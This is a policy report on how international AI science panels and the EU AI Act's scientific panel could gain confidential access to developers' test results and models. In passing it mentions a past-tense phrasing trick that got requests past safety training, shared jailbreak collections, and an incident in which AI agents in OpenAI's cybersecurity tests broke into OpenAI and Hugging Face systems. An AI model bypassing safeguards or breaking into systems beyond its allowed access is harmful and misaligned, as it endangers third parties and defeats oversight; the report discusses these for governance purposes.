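# Confidential access by international AI science panels to developers' data and models

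## International AI science panels and what they can see today

An international AI science panel is a group of experts from several countries whom governments appoint to assess the evidence on artificial intelligence. It informs governments and the public but has no power to regulate. The best-known precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which works mainly from peer-reviewed research. A panel on AI cannot rely on such research as heavily, because much of the evidence on the most capable systems belongs to the companies that train them (developers), much of which they never share. Confidential access would let a panel examine some of this evidence on condition that its members do not pass it on or publish it in full.

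Two bodies produce global assessments of AI. The older one writes the International AI Safety Report. The UK commissioned the report around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

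The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a United Nations body that the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members come from 37 countries and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026. According to the report's web page, the panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027. Neither body has a statutory basis, whereas the European Union's scientific panel does.

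### What the mandates provide

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, sets the UN panel's mandate. The panel is responsible for "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, in an annual summary report and optional thematic briefs. It may set up working groups and "may also consult informally with external experts", but the resolution contains no other provision on outside sources. It has no clauses on obtaining evidence from companies, obliging companies or states to answer questions, or handling confidential material. It mentions the private sector by name only once, as a possible donor. Candidates for the panel must disclose conflicts of interest but do not have to sign a secrecy undertaking.

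The Assembly wrote "existing research" in the mandate rather than "published research", so members could arguably read a developer's unpublished test results under a promise of secrecy without exceeding it. Commissioning new tests on an unreleased model would be harder to square with that wording. Members can also consult a developer's engineers informally, but the engineers answer at their employer's discretion, and a panel with no confidentiality rules has little to offer in return for candour. The Assembly may reconsider the terms at its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027, and that looks like the natural time to add any such rules.

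The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024) sets out the principles and procedures for the Safety Report. It describes the reports as syntheses of scientific literature. Writers may use work that has not been peer reviewed if it is of high quality, and they must be transparent about their sources. The chair picks the writers and senior advisers, and an advisory panel of national nominees meets at least twice per report to comment on drafts.

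These rules mention confidentiality only once, in the provision that the process should be open and publicly known, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". This exception covers state secrets, and the rules make no provision for company secrets. They also don't cover asking developers for evidence, receiving it in confidence, or citing a document that readers cannot see. Citing such a document would be awkward under the principle of transparency about sources.

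The drafters meant the organisational rules only for the first report and called for a review before any later one. The UK government (2025) confirmed that the January 2025 edition followed these rules. The update log on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page shows one change after that, a new list of panel members in July 2025.

Developers take part in the Safety Report as reviewers. Bengio and colleagues list 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 edition, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Reviewers comment on a consolidated draft, and the writers decide which comments to adopt. This process does not give the panel access to the companies' internal files. If a reviewer knows from internal results that a sentence is out of date but doesn't say so, the writers have no way to tell. Part of the report's secretariat is in the UK AI Security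 Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but the published procedures include no way for the institute to pass what it learns in confidence to the writers.

### What the panels could see, and what they could not

Bengio and colleagues report that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal evaluations, while outsiders mostly do not. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds to this list logs of how users interact with the models, reports of safety incidents, and the datasets that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour after its main training. It concludes that independent verification of safety claims is nearly impossible without such material. That is a little too strong for models already on the market, because anyone can test their outputs. It holds better for models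 that outsiders have had no access to, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies run internal systems more capable than anything they sell.

Cost makes it almost impossible for an outsider to check an AI developer's results by repeating them, as one could in most sciences. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. By their figures, the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. A panel therefore has to get its evidence from the developers.

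The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described the same situation more sharply in its preliminary report. Companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and although some disclosures are compulsory, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel wrote that without standardised independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It cited the 2026 Safety Report for this passage, so its account of what developers withhold relies on another panel that also lacked private access.

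The panel described a technique meant to detect dishonesty by reading a model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs. The panel noted that, for closed models, independent experts can check such a detector only if developers give trusted evaluators deeper access than they have now.

The panel's own findings show its reliance on company publications. One passage covers the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Its sources are Anthropic's own announcement and an article on Mozilla's developer blog. Mozilla used the model and could count the bugs it had fixed, so that part has some confirmation from a user. The panel could report only the chatbot user numbers that each provider had announced, and it noted that no provider publishes a comparable figure across platforms.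 Developers therefore chose which numbers the panel had, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

The problem is worse for countries that host no developer, because expertise, computing power and data are concentrated where companies build AI. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, most UN members therefore rely on AI that they could not have built, cannot inspect or audit, and can only partly adapt to local needs. Their governments also have the fewest other sources of information about AI, so they may need a global panel most.

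The panel favoured structured dialogue between developers, member states and scientists as a remedy. It called platforms for such dialogue "critical", judged the existing ones (the AI summits, standards bodies and the industry's Frontier Model Forum) to be partial and ad hoc, and named a UN platform as one promising option. Regular dialogue might well build the familiarity that sharing depends on. But developers would still choose what to reveal, and the panel did not propose that its members be allowed to see documents or test models.

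Nor did it list lack of access among its evidence gaps. The report names seven areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- economy-wide productivity
- effects on jobs
- chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors
- environmental impact
- the AI supply chain
- whether governance instruments work
- effects on individuals and societies

The omission may mean little, because the panel presented these as examples, and they are subjects rather than causes. Still, companies plausibly hold the missing evidence on several of them. On biological misuse, for example, the panel wrote that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those test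 results are some of the most direct evidence on the risk. In economics, the panel did connect the gap to evidence held by companies, and argued that effects will stay hard to measure unless developers give national statistical systems more access. Its list of next steps includes consultations and closer engagement with the scientific community, but no request to developers for evidence.

### Trade secrets and hazardous information

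Two quite different kinds of secret tend to end up under the one word "confidential".

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret, and the law protects it only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A good example is the make-up of a training dataset, which includes what the developer collected, how it filtered the material, and in what proportions it mixed the parts. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold this information, such as intellectual property and competitive advantage, but add that withholding it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work.

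Hazardous information is detail that could help someone cause serious harm. The standard example is a working method for defeating a model's safeguards. Mild versions have already been published, such as the finding that phrasing a harmful request in the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. Publishing a reliable method that works on a current model with real knowledge of pathogens would be more dangerous.

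Secrecy about a training recipe protects the developer's profit, while secrecy about ways to bypass a model's safeguards protects third parties, who have no say in the arrangement. If the recipe leaks, the developer loses ground to its rivals and can sue, and it can allow disclosure whenever it likes. Publishing a bypass would endanger third parties even if the developer consented, and damages paid to the developer would not help them.

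A safety engineer at a rival company may be a good person to tell about the bypass, since the rival's model may have the same weakness, but is about the last person who should see the recipe. The recipe also loses value as methods advance, while the bypass stays dangerous until someone fixes it, which may never happen if the developer has released the model for download. Sharing the recipe also carries a legal risk that sharing the bypass does not. A developer that gives its recipe to forty people without a secrecy agreement may have failed to take reasonable steps to keep it secret, and could lose trade secret protection.

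A panel that applied the same confidentiality rule to hazardous information and commercial data would handle at least one of them wrongly. Rules strict enough for a method of bypassing a model's pathogen safeguards would also withhold ordinary commercial data that could safely be published in rounded or delayed form. Rules that let the owner decide would leave third parties dependent on the owner's judgement. Some evidence, such as a failed safety test, may be neither hazardous nor commercially sensitive but only embarrassing, and a developer can still label it confidential.

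### Proposals for a panel, and their silence on access

The UN panel grew out of a recommendation by the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Drafts of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, took up the recommendation in 2024. That August, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) reported the results of an expert workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford institute. It said that the Safety Report had no mechanism to take in classified or proprietary data, and that insisting on peer review excludes the most current information that developers hold. It recommended a broad UN process that involves governments closely and a separate, faster yearly report on advanced AI led by independent scientists.

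For private evidence, the paper suggests trusted intermediaries that would collect data from developers and filter, aggregate and anonymise anything sensitive before publication. The data might include evaluation results, deployment statistics and observed impacts. The paper suggests government safety institutes as good candidates for the role. It also mentions reporting requirements and safe harbours (legal protection for companies that report in good faith) as ways to get accurate information, and warns that conflicts of interest, legal worries and competition could distort what companies share. It states that it does not explore the mechanism in more detail. An intermediary would only partly solve the access problem, because the panel would depend on what the intermediary selected and could not examine the data behind the totals.

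The following spring, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) set out a design for the UN body while states were still negotiating it. The central committee would have excluded anyone with current ties to industry or government. Developers would have had an advisory council that met at least three times a year and commented on the draft report, and each working group could have included up to three experts with links to industry or civil society. Regular meetings were meant to encourage industry professionals, who have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks", to share more of it.

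That theory of trust may be right, but Morse and colleagues proposed no right of access and no confidentiality terms, so repeated meetings would not have resolved a developer's lawyer's objection. In any case, the General Assembly did not create the industry council.

### What an arrangement would need

Suppose a developer's internal tests suggest that an unreleased model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, and a panel wants to know how strong the evidence is. The panel's answer will be useful to a government only if five conditions are met.

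1. A reason or a duty to share. Someone at the developer has to decide to hand over the results, either because the company gains by it or because a law leaves no choice. At present the panels have only goodwill to draw on.
2. Admitted people. Forty members from 37 countries probably cannot all read the file, so someone has to choose who does, check them for conflicts and bind them to secrecy.
3. A place to examine the evidence. The readers need the test records, and perhaps the model itself, somewhere they can work properly without carrying anything away.
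4. A rule for what leaves. The readers have to be able to report a conclusion without the protocol that would help an attacker or the details that would help a competitor. Somebody other than the developer may need the last word on where that line falls.
5. A way for readers to judge the result. A health ministry that sees the sentence "the panel considers the risk substantial" cannot check the tests behind it. It can still ask who looked, how much they saw, what the developer kept back and whether anyone on the panel disagreed, and the report has to give it the answers.

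## Why developers share confidential evidence or withhold it

Unless a law requires access, a panel will see confidential evidence only when the developer expects to gain more than it loses by sharing it.

### What a developer can gain

A sceptical government is unlikely to give much weight to a company's claim that its own model is safe, but an outsider who has seen the tests can make the claim more believable. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that giving evaluators deeper access raises trust among governments, regulators and the public, partly because the developer can no longer show only its best runs.

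Developers can also learn from outside evaluators, who may have methods that a company's own staff lack and may find dangerous abilities that internal tests missed. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators with more time and context are less likely to overestimate a danger, so a company that fears an alarmist finding has some reason to share evidence. Developers probably gain less from a science panel, whose members mostly read and synthesise. Members could still usefully criticise a test's design, but they are unlikely to find a new flaw in the model.

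Sharing also gives a developer influence over the findings. If the only evidence on a new model comes from the company that built it, the company has largely decided which questions the panel can answer. If the company sends nothing, the panel has to rely on older papers and the work of the company's critics. The more a developer values this influence, the more carefully a panel should ask what the company left out.

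Sharing evidence voluntarily may also help developers forestall stricter rules. On 21 September 2026, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The call asks companies for protocols that include mandatory testing before release, with enough access for qualified evaluators, and asks UN members to explore a new international institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A developer that expects such rules has a reason to show that voluntary sharing works. The threat is currently weak for American developers. The day after the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to the Reuters account in The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security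 risks*.

Charnock and colleagues point out that companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires, and infer that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks. This inference only really holds for access as deep and as long as companies have chosen to give. A developer that gains from letting evaluators test a finished model for a few days might still lose by opening its training records.

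### What a developer can lose

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, a joint body of the main developers, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The brief warns that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". The Forum speaks for companies that would like light obligations, so its warning is partly self-interested, but the fears have some basis.

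A secrecy agreement normally preserves trade secret protection, but secrets can leak without anyone breaking the agreement. Charnock and colleagues give two examples. An evaluator who receives the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can use them to work out the model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A court can award damages afterwards, but it can't undo what a rival has learned, and an academic could hardly pay for the loss of a year's lead. Export controls may be another obstacle when panel members come from many countries.

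Sharing evidence with a panel can make a developer more vulnerable in lawsuits. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and can subpoena outsiders. Confidentiality alone doesn't usually defeat such a demand, though a judge may restrict who reads the documents. A plaintiff could therefore seek the results of a failed safety test whether or not the developer had shown them to a panel. But sharing creates new documents, such as the company's answers to the panel's questions, and gives the plaintiff a second holder to try to subpoena. It also helps prove that the company knew of a danger by a certain date. Showing outsiders advice from the company's lawyers will generally waive the privilege that protected it. Training data is especially sensitive because a copyright owner would want to see a list of its sources. A panel could reduce these risks by taking few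 notes and keeping no copies, but it would then have a poorer record with which to defend its conclusions.

Competition law restricts rivals from exchanging commercially sensitive plans, such as prices or launch dates, because the exchange lets them coordinate without an explicit agreement. A developer runs little risk by briefing scientists who do not compete with it, but the risk rises if the panel passes the information on to rivals. The Safety Report goes to 18 companies for review in draft, so if the draft included one developer's release schedule, most of its competitors would see it before the public did. Developers could also face problems under competition law if they agreed among themselves what to withhold from a panel.

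Securities law matters more than it did a year ago because OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to list their shares in the coming months, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Sound The Alarm On AI Risks At UN*. In the United States, Regulation FD stops a listed company from giving important unpublished information to investors or market professionals before everyone else. It exempts recipients who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, so it is not much of an obstacle to a panel with proper secrecy terms. Two other problems are harder to solve. A prospectus has to describe the material risks to the business, and if a company gave a panel a serious safety finding but left it out of the prospectus, that finding would help investors who later sued. Panel members who knew of the finding would also have to avoid trading on it. A cautious lawyer might well advise a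 company to share nothing new until after the listing.

Staff time is a more ordinary obstacle, but it may decide many cases. Charnock and colleagues note that employees have to set up the safeguards, negotiate terms and oversee the evaluation, that few have experience of this, and that a long evaluation can conflict with a release date. It would help to have one named contact at the company and standard terms that a panel could offer to every developer. Bad publicity is harder to deal with. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the risks if worrying behaviour in a model becomes public. A panel can keep the protocol of a test that a model failed secret, but it has to be able to report the failure if it matters.

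### The economics of staying silent

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers why a company might voluntarily disclose even unflattering facts. Suppose companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own quality and can prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie. The audience (customers, investors or governments) assumes a silent company has the average quality of all the silent ones.

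Suppose companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every company is silent, the audience assumes each one is at the average of 50, so any company above 50 gains by proving its quality. The companies still silent then range from 0 to 50 and average 25, so those above 25 gain by proving theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain.

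Boyan Jovanovic added a cost of disclosure in 1982, and unravelling then stops partway. Let the cost be c, measured in the same points as quality. A company of quality q ends up with q − c if it discloses. If all companies below some level t stay silent, their average is t/2, and a silent company gets that. A company exactly at the level t must be indifferent between the two:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

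If disclosing has a cost of 10, companies of quality below 20 stay silent. A company of quality 25 discloses because it gets 15 by disclosing and 10 by staying silent, whereas a company of quality 15 stays silent because it would get only 5 by disclosing and the same 10 by staying silent. With a cost of 30, companies of quality below 60 stay silent, and with a cost of 50 or more, no company discloses.

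The companies that withhold evidence are the worst ones, so a panel that treated the volunteers as typical would rate the industry far too highly. The true average is 50, but the companies that disclose average 60 when disclosure costs 10 and 80 when it costs 30.

A secrecy agreement lowers c by reducing the danger from rivals and bad publicity, but it also shrinks the audience that can reward a good result. Let s be the share of the audience, weighted by how much its opinion matters to the company, that learns which company disclosed what. The rest cannot tell the companies apart and assumes 50 for all of them. A company now benefits from disclosing only if s times the gain in reputation exceeds c, so the level below which companies stay silent becomes 2c/s.

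| Cost (c) | Share of audience that learns the named result (s) | Companies that stay silent | Average quality of those that disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | none, or only the very worst | 50 |
| 10 | all | below 20 | 60 |
| 30 | all | below 60 | 80 |
| 10 | one half | below 40 | 70 |
| 10 | one third | below 60 | 80 |
| 10 | one fifth | all | none disclose |

Confidentiality draws out more evidence only if it reduces a company's loss from sharing by a larger proportion than it reduces the reward. Suppose a company loses 30 by publishing openly and 10 by sharing confidentially, and its reward is proportional to the share of the relevant audience that learns its named result. If half that audience still learns the result, more companies take part than under open publication. If a third does, participation is unchanged, and if only a fifth does, fewer take part. When results are fully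 anonymous, the reward is zero because a company's good result improves its rivals' standing as much as its own, so no company has a reputational reason to take part if it would lose anything by doing so.

A panel might publish the names of the companies that took part but not their individual results. Governments could then see which companies were missing and ask about it. All participants would get the same credit regardless of their results, which would benefit companies with weak results and give those with strong results less reason to take part.

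These numbers are illustrations, and several of the assumptions behind them fail for AI:

- The audience knows that the evidence exists. This is probably the least realistic assumption, because outsiders often don't know which internal tests a developer has run, and can read little into its silence about them. A panel could fix part of this cheaply by asking each developer for a list of its tests without the results.
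- Companies can withhold but not mislead. A developer that designs its own evaluation can get a reassuring number quite honestly from an easy test.
- Disclosure costs every company the same. In reality a bad result brings more lawsuits and worse headlines than a good one, so the companies with the worst results have even more reason to keep quiet.
- Everyone agrees on what a good result is. A high score on a test of hacking ability may alarm a regulator and attract a customer.
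- The audience thinks worse of a company that stays silent. Many customers may never notice.

The evidence suggests that unravelling has not gone very far. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas", including testing before release, safety practices and the sources of training data. This opacity could hardly have lasted if disclosure did developers little harm and audiences punished silence. Either disclosure does too much harm or audiences don't react. A confidentiality agreement helps with the first problem, while the second needs governments or customers who treat a developer's silence as a bad sign.

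### What developers have shared so far

Developers do share confidential safety information with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to do so, and the Forum has piloted it among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get past their safeguards
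- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Forum credits the exchange with improving safety at its members, but doesn't report how many items were shared, give an example that an outsider could check, or say whether any member held something back. So the agreement shows that lawyers at six competing companies could accept a set of terms, but not how much the companies share under it.

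The agreement's terms help to explain why members could share this information. It mostly covers hazardous information rather than trade secrets, so sharing it gives rivals little commercial help. Each member also receives information in return. The Forum built legal and technical safeguards to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, and recipients may use the material only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security.

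A science panel could copy the narrow scope and the limits on use, but it has no jailbreaks to offer in return. It also couldn't simply join the channel, because the nine purposes include safety research and drafting internal safety policies, but not a public assessment for governments. A member would probably need new terms before it could pass on to the panel what another member had told it. The Forum plans to extend the pilot to other AI companies first, and to build further channels to governments and other interested parties as needed. Its director, Meserole (2026), testified in June that the public and policymakers need trusted channels for information about AI from industry. The Forum now serves them mainly through its public website.

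The Forum also warned that companies will limit what they share if taking part exposes them to a duty to report to regulators. A panel with no regulatory power has an advantage here if it can promise that the evidence will not reach a regulator. The promise needs an exception for imminent dangers that the developer is ignoring, because the panel's readers would otherwise have to stay silent about them. Developers will want that exception to be narrow.

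Evaluators outside the Forum have had uneven access to models. Charnock and colleagues report that some had no access before release, some had less than a week, and others had more than 20 working days. In their example of short access, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Charnock and colleagues also found some recent improvement, including longer evaluations and access to models' written reasoning.

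This was a case of cooperation, and one of the two evaluators was a government institute with its own technical staff. A panel of part-time scientists with no confidentiality rules is unlikely to get better terms. Published evaluation reports may also make developers look more open than they are, because refusals produce no report and usually stay unknown unless one of the parties announces them.

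### What industry asked for when the UN panel was designed

The first draft of the UN panel's terms of reference said the panel would provide scientific assessments, "including by undertaking analysis". Two business associations asked the negotiators to narrow this. One of them, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), wanted a clear statement that the panel does not conduct new research. It proposed that the panel "synthesize, distil and collate information" from other bodies, such as the OECD and the AI safety institutes. ICC also stressed intellectual property rights, and wanted private-sector scientists on the panel because much of the expertise is in the private sector.

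The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) made similar requests. It called industry representation on the panel essential and twice inserted a reference to building on "existing research". The draft had the panel "provide" scientific assessments, and CCIA apparently wanted it to "promote" scientific understanding instead.

The final resolution limits the panel to existing research, as both associations had asked, but keeps the word "analysing" and reserves no seats for companies. Their lobbying may not have decided this, since governments could have had their own reasons to want a panel that summarises research. Neither association offered the panel evidence or proposed terms on which companies might provide it. If the negotiators had accepted all the associations' requests, industry would have had influence over the findings and the panel would have had no way to generate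 evidence independently.

On a more generous reading of ICC's proposal, a panel could learn a good deal indirectly by collating results from safety institutes, which do see unreleased models. That would work only if developers let the institutes share what they had learned in confidence, which ICC didn't address. Many members of both associations do not train advanced models, so the associations' positions may not be those of any particular developer.

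### The invitation of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and publicly encouraged outside experts, "including from frontier AI labs & safety institutes", to engage with the panel. The brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examines an incident during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests in which AI agents broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

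The panel had unusually good material for this brief. It drew on disclosures by OpenAI and the company that was attacked, wider research, and an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. It could report, as dpa-AFX noted, that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had less to gain from silence than a developer normally does, because the other company could describe the attack without OpenAI's help. When a developer's internal test produces a worrying result, no other company is in a position to disclose it.

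The Secretary-General addressed his invitation to experts and did not mention companies' evidence or offer confidentiality terms, so a developer's engineers would still need their employer's permission to share test records with the panel.

Two days later three chief executives briefed the UN Security Council. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, also spoke at the meeting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises the executives' requests. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for secure channels through which governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts could share information about new vulnerabilities and threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most capable models. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face went furthest and suggested making it mandatory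 to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did.

In Xinhua's account, none of the three offered evidence to the panel or took up the Secretary-General's invitation. Altman's channels and Amodei's verification systems would serve governments first, and a panel would benefit only if the arrangements included it. Delangue's proposal would help a panel more directly, since it concerns raw records and doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. Hugging Face would also give up less under it than the other two companies, because its business is built on openly shared models and the traces Delangue most wanted to see were OpenAI's.

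## Legal powers to require access

Under a legal duty to answer, developers would no longer decide whether to share information. The European Union has enacted such a duty. Its AI Act of 2024 provides for a scientific panel of independent experts and lets the panel ask the European Commission to demand documents from a developer, so that the panel has the information it needs, as the European Commission's *Recital 163* explains. The panel mainly helps enforce a law, but its procedure for obtaining evidence is detailed enough to show where a similar procedure for a global panel could stall.

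### What the AI Act provides

Under *Article 68*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission picks the panel's experts for their technical knowledge and their independence from any AI provider. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone and must keep whatever they obtain in their work confidential.

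Article 90 of the Act, in the Commission's online edition, lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's strictest category (models with "systemic risk", whose failures could do damage across the EU). Because the panel needs only a reason to suspect this, it can base an alert on public material. An alert requires the support of a majority of members, which is 31 on a panel of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to launch measures or close the alert.

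*Article 91* covers documents. The Commission normally uses it to check whether a developer complies with the Act, but may also demand information at the panel's request if the panel's tasks make that necessary and proportionate. The demand must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The paragraph on panel requests cites Article 68(2) for the panel's tasks, apparently by mistake, since 68(2) lists the qualifications for membership and the tasks are in 68(3). The implementing rules cite the right paragraph, so the error probably won't matter much, though a developer's lawyer might use it to challenge a demand.

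*Article 92* covers access to the model itself. The AI Office may evaluate a model to judge compliance when documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. It can demand access through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission may appoint panel members to run the evaluation, but they do so as individual experts working on its behalf, so the panel as a body doesn't get this access. If the appointment could compromise a member's impartiality in a task for the panel, the Commission gives that task to someone else.

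### A request for evidence, step by step

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, adopted in March 2025, sets out the procedure for obtaining documents. For example, the panel might need a developer's internal test results to advise on whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

1. The Commission consults the panel's chair and appoints one member as rapporteur, who leads the task, and two as contributors.
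2. The rapporteur drafts a request. At least a third of the panel has to authorise it, so 20 members out of 60.
3. The request names the rapporteur and contributors and states its purpose. It must show that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the information, and that the amount and detail requested do not go beyond what the task needs.
4. The AI Office judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It has two weeks, but the two weeks run only from a complete request, and a request is incomplete for as long as the Office is waiting for more details from the panel.
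5. If the Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to send the developer a binding request. If it disagrees, it gives the panel its reasons.
6. Once the answer arrives, the rapporteur declares that he or she will use it solely for the stated purpose, and describes the safeguards for handling it. The Office can still refuse access if it sees "reasonably foreseeable risks related to data security or confidentiality".
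7. The rapporteur and the two contributors read the material through secure means that the Office provides. Their access is temporary, and they can apply for an extension if they can justify it.

The Regulation does not specify a number of days for that access and gives the panel no appeal against a refusal. It also gives the AI Office influence at nearly every stage. The Office runs the panel's secretariat with the Commission's research centre, judges the request and controls the reading. It must regularly report requests and decisions to a board of member states, so governments would notice a pattern of refusals, though the public might not.

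Step 3 may be the hardest, because the panel has to justify the scope and detail of its request for documents it has never seen. A sensible first request would be for a list of the developer's tests, which would reveal little. A second request could then name the relevant tests.

Under the purpose limit, a rapporteur who obtained test records to advise on test design, and then found a serious danger in them, would have promised to use them only for that advice. A request should probably also include a possible alert in its stated purpose, which it can do because the Act counts alerts among the panel's tasks.

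At most three of the panel's 60 members read the evidence, and the rest have to rely on their account of it. The panel publishes its opinions except where they would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests. That list omits hazardous information, which suggests the drafters were thinking mainly of companies' secrets. The panel would need another ground for withholding hazardous information, such as the members' general duty of secrecy.

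Lawyers disagree about how well the Act separates confidential disclosure from publication. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) called the lack of such a distinction one of the Act's most significant conceptual omissions. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a layered scheme in which narrower audiences receive sensitive information under confidentiality, while the public gets a summary of the training content. This description fits the panel's route better, since the Regulation specifies who may see the information and excludes everyone else.

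### Whether anyone has used the route

The Commission appointed the panel in early June 2026, according to La Tecnica della Scuola's *AI Scientific Panel e Advisory Forum dell'Unione Europea*. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, and each has signed a confidentiality declaration. On 9 October they held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. They first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

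The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions no alert and no request for a developer's documents. Either could still have happened, because the Regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish alerts or requests. But the panel was then only five months old, and the Commission had been able to compel answers for only three months, so it would be no surprise if nobody had used this route yet.

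The Commission has used its own powers. In late August it sent developers its first binding requests for information, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the news site Euractiv. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the safety questions covered:

- how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
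- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor a model once the public can use it

Other requests concerned copyright, but accounts differ on how many companies received them. Euractiv and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* put the number at more than 30. According to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), the Commission said on 1 September that more than 30 was the total for safety and copyright together. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported Virkkunen's later figures of about ten companies for safety and about twenty for copyright, which suggest that 30 was the total. She also named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa's *Brüssel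 fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

A science panel would very much want the answers to those safety questions. But the Commission asked the questions to check compliance, and the Regulation lets the panel seek access only to documents that the Commission has requested at the panel's instigation. The AI Office could still choose to show some of the answers to panel members it asks for advice, since they already have a duty of secrecy.

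The same gap affects everything companies hand over informally, which may well be most of what they provide. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months. In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office calls such dialogues its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for when dialogue is not enough.

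Before August, the Commission had few ways to get access other than negotiation. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described it as relying on negotiated access to American models. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The same article reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Those 40 people would have to read the answers from about ten of the world's most advanced developers, and they would also have to handle any request from the panel.

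### Carrying a duty over to a global panel

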